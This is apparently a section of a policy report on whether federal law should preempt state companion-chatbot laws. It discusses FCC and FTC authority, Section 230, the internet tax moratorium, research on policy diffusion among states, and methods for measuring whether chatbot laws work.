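An agency can therefore preempt state law by deciding not to use a power it holds. The FCC could not do so in 2018 because it no longer held the power.

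New York went further than California in 2021 by requiring most internet providers to offer low-income households a basic service for no more than $15 a month. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld the law 2–1, holding that Congress had not reserved broadband price regulation for the federal government and that the FCC had given up the power to override New York's rule. Providers had welcomed the 2018 repeal partly because it removed the threat of federal price regulation, but New York could now regulate their prices instead. When the law took effect in January 2025, AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service in the state, much as Slingshot AI later withdrew its therapy app from Illinois.

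The FCC tried to restore federal net neutrality rules in 2024, but the Sixth Circuit struck them down in January 2025, holding that the best reading of the statute makes broadband an information service. The Supreme Court had recently told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, so the FCC can no longer count on courts to accept whichever classification it prefers. The ruling left the country without federal net neutrality rules, while California enforces its own. Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reports that a cable industry group argued in September 2026 that the FCC can stop states from regulating broadband prices.

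### Can an agency preempt state AI laws?

In a September 2025 inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks, the FCC raised the possibility of preempting state AI laws. Twenty-three attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). They described state laws on AI-set rents, scams and similar subjects, and argued that none was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks", as quoted in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. After President Trump's December order asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard, its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency was "open-minded" about the outcome, FedScoop reported.

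The FCC would have a weaker case against chatbot laws than it had against net neutrality laws. It once had power over broadband and gave it up, but Congress has never given it power over AI. The 1996 Act lets it remove barriers to telecommunications service, which a companion chatbot does not provide. In *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, Spiwak calls success "highly unlikely", even though he wants Congress to preempt these laws. The advocacy group Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* reaches the same conclusion from the opposite side of the policy debate. Spiwak also warns other supporters of light regulation that stretching the Communications Act to cover AI could greatly expand the FCC's own powers.

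The agency has stronger legal authority over telephones. In October 2026 it was considering an order, requested by AT&T, to preempt California's rules on retiring copper telephone lines (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules*). However a court might rule on that order, copper lines are at least part of the network Congress told the FCC to regulate.

One line of cases helps operators. In *Charter v. Lange* (2018), another dispute over internet phone calls, the Eighth Circuit held that any state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of leaving such services unregulated. Iowa and Nebraska are in that circuit, and both have companion chatbot laws that take effect in 2027. An operator could argue that a chatbot is also an information service because it generates and retrieves information over a network.

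That argument might not survive in the Supreme Court. When the Court declined to review *Charter* in 2019, Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that it was "doubtful" whether a policy of nonregulation counts as law under the Supremacy Clause. Thomas's majority opinion in *Hencely* in 2026 requires preemption to rest on the Constitution or a valid statute, which makes the Eighth Circuit's rule look even weaker.

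The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more relevant authority, because Congress has given it power over deceptive business practices. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI accuracy. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, a law like Colorado's original AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC cannot preempt state law. That goes a little too far, because a valid FTC rule could displace a conflicting state law, although a policy statement is not a binding rule.

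Broadband Breakfast's list of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws, as of November 29, 2026, includes no FCC rule. Supporters of preemption will therefore need Congress to act. One bill, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It preserves state protections for minors and state rules for companies that deploy AI, so most companion chatbot laws would remain in force. On November 19, Trahan proposed also letting states keep any law more protective than the bill.

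### Section 230 and lawsuits over online speech

In another part of the 1996 Act, now known as Section 230, Congress itself displaced state law without replacing it. A year earlier, a New York court had held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a company could reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all.

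Section 230 removed this risk. It provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from someone else, and it bars suits under any state law inconsistent with that rule. If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. The protection helps small websites as well as large ones, since none could check every post for defamation.

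Congress left federal criminal law and intellectual property law in place, but it did not require services to remove harmful posts or compensate people harmed by them. Online services therefore gained protection from many lawsuits without having to meet federal safety standards like those for car manufacturers. Congress later added some narrow duties, such as a 2025 requirement that platforms remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. In the 29 years before that requirement, Section 230 blocked many of the state claims that victims might have brought against platforms.

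### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot's own words?

Section 230's protection applies only to information from "another information content provider", and the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. OpenAI's system composes ChatGPT's replies. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, told the libertarian magazine Reason that it does not protect a company's chatbot when the chatbot composes the words. Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court argument in 2023, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, though a judge's remarks at argument have no legal force.

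AI companies could reply that a chatbot only "remixes" what other people wrote in its training data, or that it follows the user's instructions. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defence should fail when a plaintiff can prove that a false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. All writers rearrange existing words, and the law still treats them as authors. The same argument works for the Raines, whose complaint concerns replies that ChatGPT composed for their son.

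Some cases are harder to decide. A chatbot that accurately quotes a web page is more like a search engine, and Section 230 might protect that part of its answer. Users write the descriptions of many Character.AI characters, so the company could argue that the user supplied a character's personality, but the company's model still composed each message.

According to Fortune (2025), courts had not settled the question by October 2025, and Character Technologies had not raised Section 230 as a defence in Megan Garcia's suit. The few rulings since then mostly favour plaintiffs. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, decided in March 2026, a federal judge let claims over advertising proceed on the theory that Meta's generative AI tools could make it a creator of the unlawful content. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, think Section 230 may stop protecting platforms from such claims if other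 courts agree. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the judge was only deciding whether to dismiss the case, and that the decision binds no other court.

Families can also avoid the question by suing over a product's design rather than harmful speech. Garcia's lawyers did this, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence against the state's claims about Instagram's design, according to Crowell's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. If a company cannot use Section 230 to defend features built around other people's posts, it will struggle to defend features built around its own software's replies that way.

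Even an unsuccessful Section 230 defence can delay a case. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on August 10, the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant it immunity. Families suing chatbot companies in federal courts in that circuit should therefore reach the evidence stage sooner. Writing for the digital rights group EFF, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will now have to fight long and costly suits before a court dismisses them. This is a serious problem for a small forum that hosts other people's posts, but less so for a company answering for its own product.

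Congress could settle whether Section 230 protects generative AI with a one-sentence amendment. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from that protection. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and it never became law. If the Supreme Court later read Section 230 to cover chatbot replies, the statute could preempt negligence suits and part of Washington's private right of action. Requirements for notices and age checks would be less likely to be preempted, because an operator can meet them without being held liable for what a chatbot writes.

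### The temporary ban on internet taxes

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws often present it as a pause while Congress writes national rules. Congress tried a similar pause in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years but let states that already taxed it continue. The act also barred taxes that singled out online commerce, but not ordinary sales taxes on goods bought online.

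The Act created a commission of government and business representatives to recommend a permanent policy. The commission could not reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations on taxes, but Congress kept extending the ban.

| Congress acted | Ban extended to |
|---|---|
| October 1998 | October 2001 |
| November 2001 | November 2003 |
| December 2004 | November 2007 |
| October 2007 | November 2014 |
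| 2014 and 2015, in several short extensions | October 2016 |
| February 2016 | No end date |

The ban lapsed twice, in 2001 and from November 2003 to December 2004, and Congress applied the 2004 extension retroactively. The permanent ban ended the exception for states with older taxes, so the seven states still relying on it had to stop taxing internet access by July 2020.

A temporary ban on state laws can last because the companies that benefit from it have a strong reason to defend it, while states that never passed a law lose nothing when Congress renews it. Congress had likewise replaced its temporary ban on state cigarette advertising rules with one with no end date.

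Two examples are too few to show how often temporary bans become permanent. Few members of Congress wanted to defend letting the tax ban expire, because it would have looked like a tax increase, whereas letting a ban on chatbot laws expire would allow states to protect children, which is popular. Still, the record gives state legislators good reason to doubt that a three-year or five-year pause would end on schedule. Congress could make a promise to end the pause more credible by having it end early if federal safety rules had not passed by a fixed date, though a later Congress could repeal that condition.

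### Did light regulation help the internet grow?

The main defence of this approach is that American internet companies grew enormously under it. When the FCC repealed net neutrality, it pointed to "two decades of flourishing innovation" before the 2015 rules and found only a handful of incidents in which providers had interfered with traffic. It also predicted that lighter rules would encourage companies to extend broadband to poor and rural areas. Masnick, Gellis and colleagues argue in *intermediary liability*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, that heavy regulation and liability for users' posts kept European companies from competing with American ones.

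Section 230 is the most convincing example. A site liable for millions of strangers' posts would probably have removed anything controversial or stopped accepting posts. Protection from state lawsuits could therefore have helped social media and review sites grow, and critics of the law have to account for what users would have lost without it.

It is much harder to measure how much growth Section 230 caused. The law took effect in every state at once, so researchers cannot compare states with and without it, as they did with seat-belt laws. Comparing the United States with Europe is a poor substitute, because American companies also had a large market with one main language, more venture capital and an early lead in computing, and they won European customers while obeying European law.

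Light regulation is also different from preemption. For much of the period the FCC praised, few states tried to regulate broadband, so companies might have grown just as fast if states had been free to regulate it. In *Mozilla*, the D.C. Circuit accepted the FCC's reasoning without settling the economic question, observing that on such issues "hard and convincing quantitative data would be difficult to find".

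The tax ban allowed a better test because some states kept their taxes. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office found that these taxes had no statistically significant effect on whether households bought broadband. The taxes were small, so the result does not show that costlier state rules would be harmless. It does suggest that an industry can grow quickly with very little help from a preemption law.

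The best argument for Section 230 is that a forum cannot read every post before users see it, and a chatbot operator could say the same of its chatbot's replies. But the operator chooses how to train, test and monitor the chatbot, and can change it after a dangerous conversation. A forum has no such control over the people who post on it. Lawsuits could therefore push an operator to make its chatbot safer, whereas similar suits might have pushed a forum to close.

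## Do states learn from one another's policies?

Unlike Section 230, which took effect in every state at once, state chatbot laws start at different times and impose different duties, so researchers may be able to compare their effects. Supporters of state regulation often rely on this point when they invoke laboratory federalism, the theory that states test policies whose results other states and Congress can then use. This works only if someone measures the results and officials elsewhere act on them.

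The metaphor of states as laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 Supreme Court case about ice. Oklahoma required a licence to make or sell ice, and gave out new licences only where the existing supply was inadequate. Ernest Liebmann, who had no licence, argued that the law arbitrarily interfered with his liberty. The Court agreed and barred Oklahoma from enforcing it, according to Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. In a passage reprinted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024), Brandeis wrote that a state whose citizens agree may "serve as a laboratory" and try out new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

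In his dissent, Brandeis asked judges to leave a state's economic policy alone. The dissent gives members of Congress a reason to value state experiments, but it does not limit their power to preempt state law.

### Who takes the first risk?

In *Risk Taking and Reelection*, Rose-Ackerman (1980) questioned whether federalism promotes innovation at all. Politicians who want to be re-elected have little reason to take a risk if other states can wait and copy whatever succeeds.

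Suppose a trial costs a state $10 million and has a 50 percent chance of finding a rule worth $12 million to each state that adopts it. The state's expected gain is $6 million, so it would lose $4 million on average by running the trial. If all fifty states could copy a successful rule, their combined expected gain would be $300 million. No state runs the trial, even though the country would be $290 million better off on average. The country would gain from as many as five independent trials. The fifth would matter only if the first four had failed, but it would still add $18.75 million to the states' combined expected gain, which is more than its $10 million cost.

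Cheaper trials don't fully solve the problem. If a trial costs 4, a state acting alone will run it because it expects to gain 6. But if a neighbour is already running one, a second trial helps the state only when the neighbour's fails and its own succeeds. That happens a quarter of the time, so the second trial is worth only 3 to the state, less than it costs. The state therefore waits for its neighbour's result, which economists call free-riding.

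Twelve states passed companion chatbot laws without waiting for anyone's results. That does not refute Rose-Ackerman's argument about free-riding, because passing a law is not the same as running an experiment. Legislators get credit as soon as they pass a law, and operators pay most of the cost of compliance. States have more reason to free-ride on evaluation, since one state pays for a study that every other state can read. California's crisis-referral counts, which leave out the number of users, fit this pattern.

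Free-riding can also have a useful side effect. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, points out that a local policymaker learns more from trying something new than from repeating a neighbour's experiment. States that want to learn should therefore choose different rules, but many of the chatbot bills drew on similar texts.

### What a later federal rule does to state experiments

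Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, model both which policies states try and whether they experiment at all. Applied to chatbots, the model would have two states that differ over how strict the rules should be. Each picks a policy and decides whether to pay for a trial that might make it work better. A state whose trial fails can adopt its neighbour's successful policy, but benefits less the further that policy is from what it wanted.

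Both states would usually do better if each tested something closer to the other's preference, because the results would then be more useful to both. But when the states' preferences are fairly similar, the model predicts that each will test a more extreme policy than it wants, so that the other will find copying unattractive and run its own trial. States with very different preferences test what they want, since neither is much tempted to copy.

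Now suppose both states know that the federal government will later impose one of their policies on both. It will prefer a policy that succeeded or, if the results are equal, the one closer to the national median voter. The states then compete to have their own policy chosen, in what Callander and Harstad call a "policy tournament". Each state has an extra reason to run a trial, because if both policies fail, its neighbour's may be imposed on it. It may also move its policy towards the centre to improve its chances.

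But a uniform policy can also force a state to give up a rule that suits it for another state's equally successful one. In the two-state model, the tournament's benefits can outweigh this loss only if each trial is more likely to fail than to succeed. With more states, the tournament can help only if a trial's chance of success is below one divided by the number of states, or 2 percent for fifty states.

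In a 2015 interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Callander called federal guidance "exactly what's needed" to get the most from state laboratories. His 2013 model with Harstad gives that view little support in a country of fifty states, unless nearly all their experiments fail. But the fifty-state version leaves out an important benefit of federal policy, the savings from having a single rule. When Callander and Harstad add such savings to the two-state version, a uniform policy is better if they are large enough. Nobody has a good estimate of these savings for chatbot laws.

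Timing also matters, because in the model states run their trials before the federal government spreads a result. If Congress preempted chatbot laws now, nine of the twelve would not yet have taken effect. A moratorium would fit the model even less well, because Congress would not adopt any state's rule and so no state could win the tournament.

### When officials copy success

Policies can spread without anyone learning whether they work. The Center for the Study of Federalism distinguishes learning from competition and imitation. Competition led several states to start lotteries because their residents were crossing the border to buy tickets. Political scientists call all three processes policy diffusion, and warn that imitation and competition can spread bad ideas as well as good ones.

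The clearest evidence of learning comes from children's health insurance. In 1997 Congress gave states money to insure children in low-income families and let them design their own programmes. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, compared each pair of states in each year from 1998 to 2001 to see whether one had changed its programme to resemble the other's. States were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that cut costs, and it influenced legislatures more than administrative agencies.

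Officials in those states had advantages that chatbot regulators lack. The programmes shared a goal set by Congress, and anyone could compare states by the share of poor children still uninsured.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to distinguish the reasons antismoking rules spread among the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. They examined rules on government buildings, restaurants and sales to young people, and first tested each explanation on its own.

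| Explanation | What they measured | Change in a city's odds of adopting a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Another 10 percent of the state's population lives in cities with the rule | 49 percent higher |
| Competition | Three nearby cities of equal size lack the rule | 14 percent lower |
| Imitation | The nearest larger city has the rule | Three times as high |
| State pressure | The state has its own rule | 26 percent lower |
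| State pressure | The state preempts local rules | 94 percent lower |

Shipan and Volden still found support for all four explanations when they tested them together. The effect of imitation faded fastest, and larger cities were better at learning from others.

Shipan and Volden measure learning indirectly, by how many people a rule covered rather than whether it worked. They defend this measure by noting that cities rarely repealed these rules and that other research had found the rules effective. Neither defence is available yet for chatbot laws. If ten more states copied Washington's hourly reminder next year, that would show only that legislators liked it.

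Local laws can also reduce the pressure for wider action. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, examined how city antismoking rules affected state legislatures. City rules made a state law more likely where legislators had good salaries, long sessions and plenty of staff, but less likely where they had little time or help, perhaps because the people who cared most had already got what they wanted. On balance, city rules made a state law less likely in just over half the states.

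Debate in Congress can have a similar effect on the states. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* found that national discussion of health policy made states with less professional legislatures and weak health lobbies less likely to act, possibly because they hoped Congress would act instead. Chatbot legislation has not obviously slowed in this way, since ten of the twelve states acted after the White House had called for preemption, though nobody knows how many other states held back.

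### Party loyalty and office routine

Most of this evidence about learning predates 2002, and politics has changed since. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) followed 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. For each policy, they asked whether the states that had already adopted it were unusually similar to a state that had not. For their geographic measure, suppose sixteen states have a policy and Idaho does not. If five of the sixteen are among the fifteen states nearest to Idaho, about as many as chance would produce, the measure is close to 0. If ten are, it is close to 1. They built equivalent measures for population and economy, voting patterns, and party control of state government.

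Until the 1990s, a state was most likely to follow its neighbours, but since 2000 party control has been the best predictor. In the 2010s, a state run by one party had almost twice the odds of adopting a policy when the party-control measure was 1 rather than 0, compared with about one and a half times the odds for the geography measure. Party control mattered about as much after DellaVigna and Kim accounted for what each state's voters wanted, which suggests that party leaders have more influence than local demand.

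From 1990 to 2020, when one party took full control of a state government that the parties had shared, the state's chance of adopting a policy that party favoured rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with policies the other party favoured. From 1950 to 1989, there was no such rise.

Party politics can outweigh residents' needs when states decide whether to adopt a policy, as with the expansion of Medicaid, the health programme for poor people. Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government initially paid the full cost of covering newly eligible adults in states that expanded the programme, and later 90 percent. Republican-voting states were slower to expand it, even though a larger share of their residents stood to benefit.

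The most worrying result for laboratory federalism is that, among 53 policies economists had already evaluated, party politics had become more important to the spread of both effective and ineffective ones. But DellaVigna and Kim could not measure the effectiveness of most of their 602 policies, so they could not test how much evidence matters in general.

Chatbot laws look less partisan than many recent policies. Democrats led eight of the twelve states that passed companion chatbot laws, and Republicans led the other four. The laws in Republican-led Idaho and Democratic-led Colorado have much the same scope. Legislators may therefore be willing to look at results from states led by the other party.

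Experiments on local officials give some reason for optimism. Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, described other cities' zoning and home-foreclosure policies to municipal officials across the country and asked whether they wanted to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less interested. Their interest rose if the description stressed that the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Officials who want to learn more about a policy may still be far from changing a law, but the result suggests that a study covering both Idaho and Washington would persuade more people than a study of Washington alone.

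Officials may also fail to use evidence for reasons unrelated to party. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) tracked 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to government services. Most tested a small change to a letter or email, such as simpler wording on a notice about unpaid traffic fines. The cities had chosen the questions, helped design the trials and received the results.

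Cities kept using the new version in only 27 percent of cases. The strength of the evidence made little difference, as they adopted 30 percent of the changes that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25 percent of those that had appeared to make things worse. Whether the city already sent the letter mattered much more. Cities adopted the new wording 67 percent of the time when they already sent the letter, but only 12 percent of the time when the letter was new. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia, because changing the words in a routine mailing is easier than starting a new one.

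A state that requires a reminder every three hours could switch to an hourly one more easily than a state with no chatbot law could introduce one. Legislators could make the change easier still by letting an agency revise the interval and setting a date by which it must consider the evidence. Colorado's attorney general can already write rules under that state's chatbot law.

### The welfare experiments of the 1990s

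In the early 1990s, many states wanted to change Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash welfare programme. Federal officials could waive the programme's rules for a state, but in return they generally required it to keep some randomly chosen families under the old rules and have independent researchers compare them with families under the new rules. The federal government shared the cost of the research.

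This arrangement largely solved the free-rider problem, because a state could not adopt its new policy without paying for part of the evaluation. Random assignment also gave better evidence than comparing states. Families in both groups lived in the same places and faced the same job market, so a lasting difference between them probably came from the rules.

Minnesota, for example, let parents keep more of their welfare benefits when they found work. Employment and income both rose among single parents who had received welfare for a long time, though the programme cost the government more than the old one.

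New Jersey's experiment was harder to interpret. The state stopped increasing a family's payment when a mother on welfare had another child. Many mothers in the comparison group wrongly believed that this "family cap" applied to them, which blurred the difference between the groups. More than a dozen other states adopted a family cap before the evaluators' final report came out in 1998.

In August 1996 Congress also acted without waiting for the results, replacing the whole programme with fixed grants to the states and a five-year limit on federally funded aid for most families. States no longer needed waivers for most changes and no longer had to evaluate them. The experiments taught researchers a great deal about welfare, but many of the results came too late to inform Congress's decision. Minnesota's final results appeared in 2000.

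Waivers that let states depart from federal rules do not guarantee good evidence unless officials insist on it. *The Promise and Peril of Executive Federalism* (2006) describes a "gusher" of varied Medicaid waivers under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office found that evaluations of such waivers were often late or too limited to guide policy.

Congress could borrow part of this model for chatbots by paying for evaluations in states that agree to collect comparable data. Requiring states to get a federal waiver to keep stricter chatbot laws would be riskier. States needed permission to change welfare because they were spending federal money under federal rules. If they needed permission to protect children from chatbots, an administration that opposed state AI laws could refuse it.

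### National networks as the laboratories

Law professors Charles Tyler and Heather Gerken argue in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (2022) that states do little of the policy experimenting themselves. Interest groups, activists and their funders develop policies, draft bills and persuade legislators to pass them, often in many states at once. Tyler and Gerken call these national networks the real laboratories. They conclude that courts should set fair rules for competition between networks and stop trying to protect the independence of individual states.

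The Center for the Study of Federalism cites the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council, which helped spread "Stand Your Ground" self-defence laws, and the State Innovation Exchange, which gives model bills to liberal legislators. Chatbot laws fit this pattern well. Google supported closely related bills in several states, and the privacy organisation EPIC offers legislators its own bill.

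Networks can overcome the problem Rose-Ackerman describes. A single state would not spend 10 on a trial it expects to return 6, but a national group that cares about all fifty states would spend 10 for an expected return of 300 across them. Networks can also spread good ideas quickly between legislatures.

However, a group that already knows which bill it wants has little reason to pay for a study that might show the bill doesn't work. Google would gain from evidence that light rules are enough, and EPIC from evidence that they are not. Tyler and Gerken are probably right about who writes and spreads many state policies. But states, unlike networks, have the legal power to make every operator report the same data, including results that no lobbyist wants to publish.

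### Why suicide counts will not settle the question

Most of the families suing chatbot companies have lost a child to suicide, but a single state has too few such deaths to show whether its new law worked.

In a state with one million teenagers and a teenage suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, an average of 100 teenagers die by suicide each year. A chatbot law that reduced suicides by 10 percent would prevent 10 deaths a year. But the number also varies by chance. If deaths occur independently of one another, the standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is roughly the square root of the expected number, or 10 deaths. Even if the law did nothing, the state would record 90 deaths or fewer in about one year out of six.

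Suicide rates also vary by chance in states without the law, which makes a comparison harder. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 10 percent fall at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need to observe about 15 million teenagers for a year in states with the law, and as many in states without it. In practice they would need more, because suicides sometimes occur in clusters and rates change for unrelated reasons.

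A 10 percent fall is also optimistic, because it would require chatbots to play a decisive part in at least one in ten teenage suicides and the law to prevent those deaths. If the true fall were 1 percent, each group would need about 1.6 billion teenagers observed for a year, more than sixty times the number of Americans aged 12 to 17. Comparing suicide rates could therefore miss the effect of a law that saved lives, or credit a useless law with a chance fall in deaths.

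### Outcomes that researchers can measure

More common harms are easier to study. If 300 in every 100,000 teenagers visit an emergency department each year after harming themselves, one million teenagers would account for 3,000 visits. A 10 percent fall would mean 300 fewer visits, more than five times the standard deviation of about 55. Repeat visits add to the variation, but the fall would still be much easier to detect than a change of 10 deaths.

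Researchers would have to interpret these visits carefully, because a chatbot that persuades a suicidal teenager to get help might increase them. Hospitals should therefore record visits for injuries separately from visits for suicidal thoughts.

The earliest results will come from the chatbots themselves and from how people use them. Each duty suggests something different to measure.

| Duty | Early result to look for | Source |
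|---|---|---|
| Regular notice that the chatbot is not human | Minors end the conversation sooner after a notice | Operators' usage records |
| Crisis referral | The chatbot gives a hotline number when it should, and users contact the service | Test conversations and crisis services' records |
| Measures against romantic role-play | The chatbot declines to play a minor's partner | Test conversations from minors' accounts |
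| Default time limits | Minors spend less time on all chatbots combined and sleep more | Surveys of teenagers |

The survey needs to ask about all chatbots because a teenager who reaches one app's time limit may open another. It should also follow people past their 18th birthday, in case the rules only delay harm, as some studies suggest teenage driving laws do.

Test conversations would be cheap and produce results within weeks. A regulator could set up accounts for imaginary 15-year-olds in Washington and Idaho and send each chatbot the same worrying messages. If a chatbot gave a hotline number in 970 of 1,000 tests in Washington and 900 of 1,000 in Idaho, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator would still need health data to learn whether seeing the hotline number helped anyone.

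Operators' own reports are useful only if they use the same definitions. A company that lowers its threshold for detecting distress will report more crisis referrals even if its users have not changed. States could agree on common definitions without waiting for Congress. Besides usage and referrals, operators should report how many conversations they flagged for suicide risk and when they changed their model or detection software. To protect users' privacy, operators could publish only totals and let approved researchers study anonymized samples of conversations on a secure system.

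### Using the start dates

Washington's and Oregon's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and neighbouring Idaho's on July 1. For the six months in between, researchers can compare teenagers in two states where a law is in force with teenagers in one where it is not yet.

Suppose 15-year-old users in Washington and Idaho average 60 minutes a day with a companion chatbot in late 2026. By spring, the average has fallen to 48 minutes in Washington and 57 in Idaho. The 3-minute fall in Idaho probably reflects something that affected both states, such as a new version of the chatbot. Subtracting it from Washington's 12-minute fall leaves 9 minutes as the estimated effect of Washington's law. If use in Idaho drops after July 1, that would strengthen the case that the laws caused the change.

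This method works only if use in the two states would otherwise have changed in the same way, so researchers need records from before the laws take effect. Operators should preserve their 2026 data now. Without such data, a chatbot study would have the same weakness as the Needham tobacco study, whose first survey came after the town had raised its sales age.

Washington requires hourly reminders for minors, while Oregon requires them every three hours. Comparing outcomes in the two states would not isolate the effect of the interval, because Washington also restricts romantic role-play and other manipulative techniques. Twelve state laws are too few for researchers to separate the effects of many duties. They could do so for data-breach laws partly because all fifty states eventually passed one.

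Near-identical laws would make this problem worse. If every state required a reminder every three hours, researchers could compare reminders with no reminders while some states' laws had yet to take effect, but they could not learn whether hourly reminders worked better. Legislators who copy another state's bill could change one feature, such as the interval, and keep the rest.

Nationwide product changes could distort the comparison even if state laws differ. Suppose an operator responds to Washington's law by showing hourly reminders to minors everywhere, and use falls to 48 minutes a day in both Washington and Idaho. A researcher who compared only the two states might conclude that the law had no effect, when it may have reduced minors' use across the country. Researchers could detect this problem by using test accounts in several states. They could then compare operators that made the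 change with operators that didn't, but people who choose different apps may differ in other ways.

A randomised test within one app would avoid most of these difficulties. A state law that requires a reminder at least every three hours still allows an operator to show one every hour. An operator could therefore give a randomly chosen half of its teenage users in Oregon hourly reminders and the other half the legal minimum. Both groups would use the same chatbot under the same law, and an ethics board could stop the test if either group seemed to be doing worse.

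Technology companies routinely run tests like this to find out which features keep people using their products. A state could require operators to test its safety rules the same way and publish the results whether or not the rules worked.

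## The arguments compared across the cases

Congress could model a chatbot law on the rules it has written for cars, tobacco, personal data or telecoms. The table compares those rules with the two main chatbot bills and two wider AI proposals that would affect chatbots.

| Federal rule or bill | Federal rule in force when state law gave way? | Floor or ceiling | Suits for damages | Who enforces it | Standard later raised? |
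|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety standards (1966) | Yes | Ceiling, but only on subjects with a federal standard | Mostly survived | Federal regulator; states, through identical rules | Yes |
| Cigarette labels and advertising (1965, 1969) | Yes | Ceiling | Failure-to-warn claims lost; fraud and design claims survived | Federal agencies | Yes |
| Medical records (HIPAA, 1996) | Yes | Floor | Can proceed under state law | Federal health department; state attorneys general | Yes |
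| Commercial email (CAN-SPAM, 2003) | Yes | Ceiling, except on deception | General tort suits survived | Federal agencies; state attorneys general; internet providers | No |
| Liability for users' posts (Section 230, 1996) | No | Bar on most liability | Mostly blocked | Courts, when companies raise it as a defence | Slightly, with narrow duties |
| Net neutrality repeal (2018) | Only a disclosure rule | Attempted ceiling, which a court struck down | Not at issue | Federal Communications Commission; California under its own law | Briefly, until a court intervened |
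| KIDS Act, as the House passed it | Yes, in the same act | Floor | Survive | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general | Not yet law |
| GUARD Act | Yes, but no clause displaces state law | Floor | Survive | US and state attorneys general | Not yet law |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, in the same act | Ceiling on three subjects | Survive under general law | US attorney general; states that opt in | Not yet law |
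| 2025 AI moratorium | No | Ban with no federal rule | Survive under general law, if at all | Courts, in suits by companies or the government | Never passed |

Federal rules that displaced state law often improved later. Congress strengthened the cigarette warning, and regulators eventually required airbags in every new car. But companies may still send commercial email until the recipient opts out, more than twenty years after Congress displaced California's stricter rule. A federal chatbot standard could also stay weak if nobody had both the power and a reason to strengthen it.

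A Carnegie Endowment history of technology law (2025) finds that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. Congress has usually preempted state law to keep conflicting laws from splitting a national industry, to stop outlier states from imposing their rules on everyone, and to use federal expertise. Advocates of AI preemption rely mostly on the first two reasons.

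### Compliance costs and small firms

Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, warn that small AI companies won't survive the paperwork that state laws create. They put the legal fees for a simple change to a startup's privacy policy at $6,000 or more. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) adds that companies pass such costs on to consumers.

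At $6,000 a change, a startup that revised its policies separately for each of the twelve companion chatbot laws would pay at least $72,000. If it wrote one notice and one crisis protocol to satisfy all twelve, it might pay for only one or two changes. The legal work would probably cost something in between, because most of the duties overlap but a few, such as Colorado's age estimates, need separate work. Engineering and audits would cost more.

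The number of rules could also grow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and sorts them by 19 kinds of duty or restriction. Most bills never become law, but a company may still have to track them.

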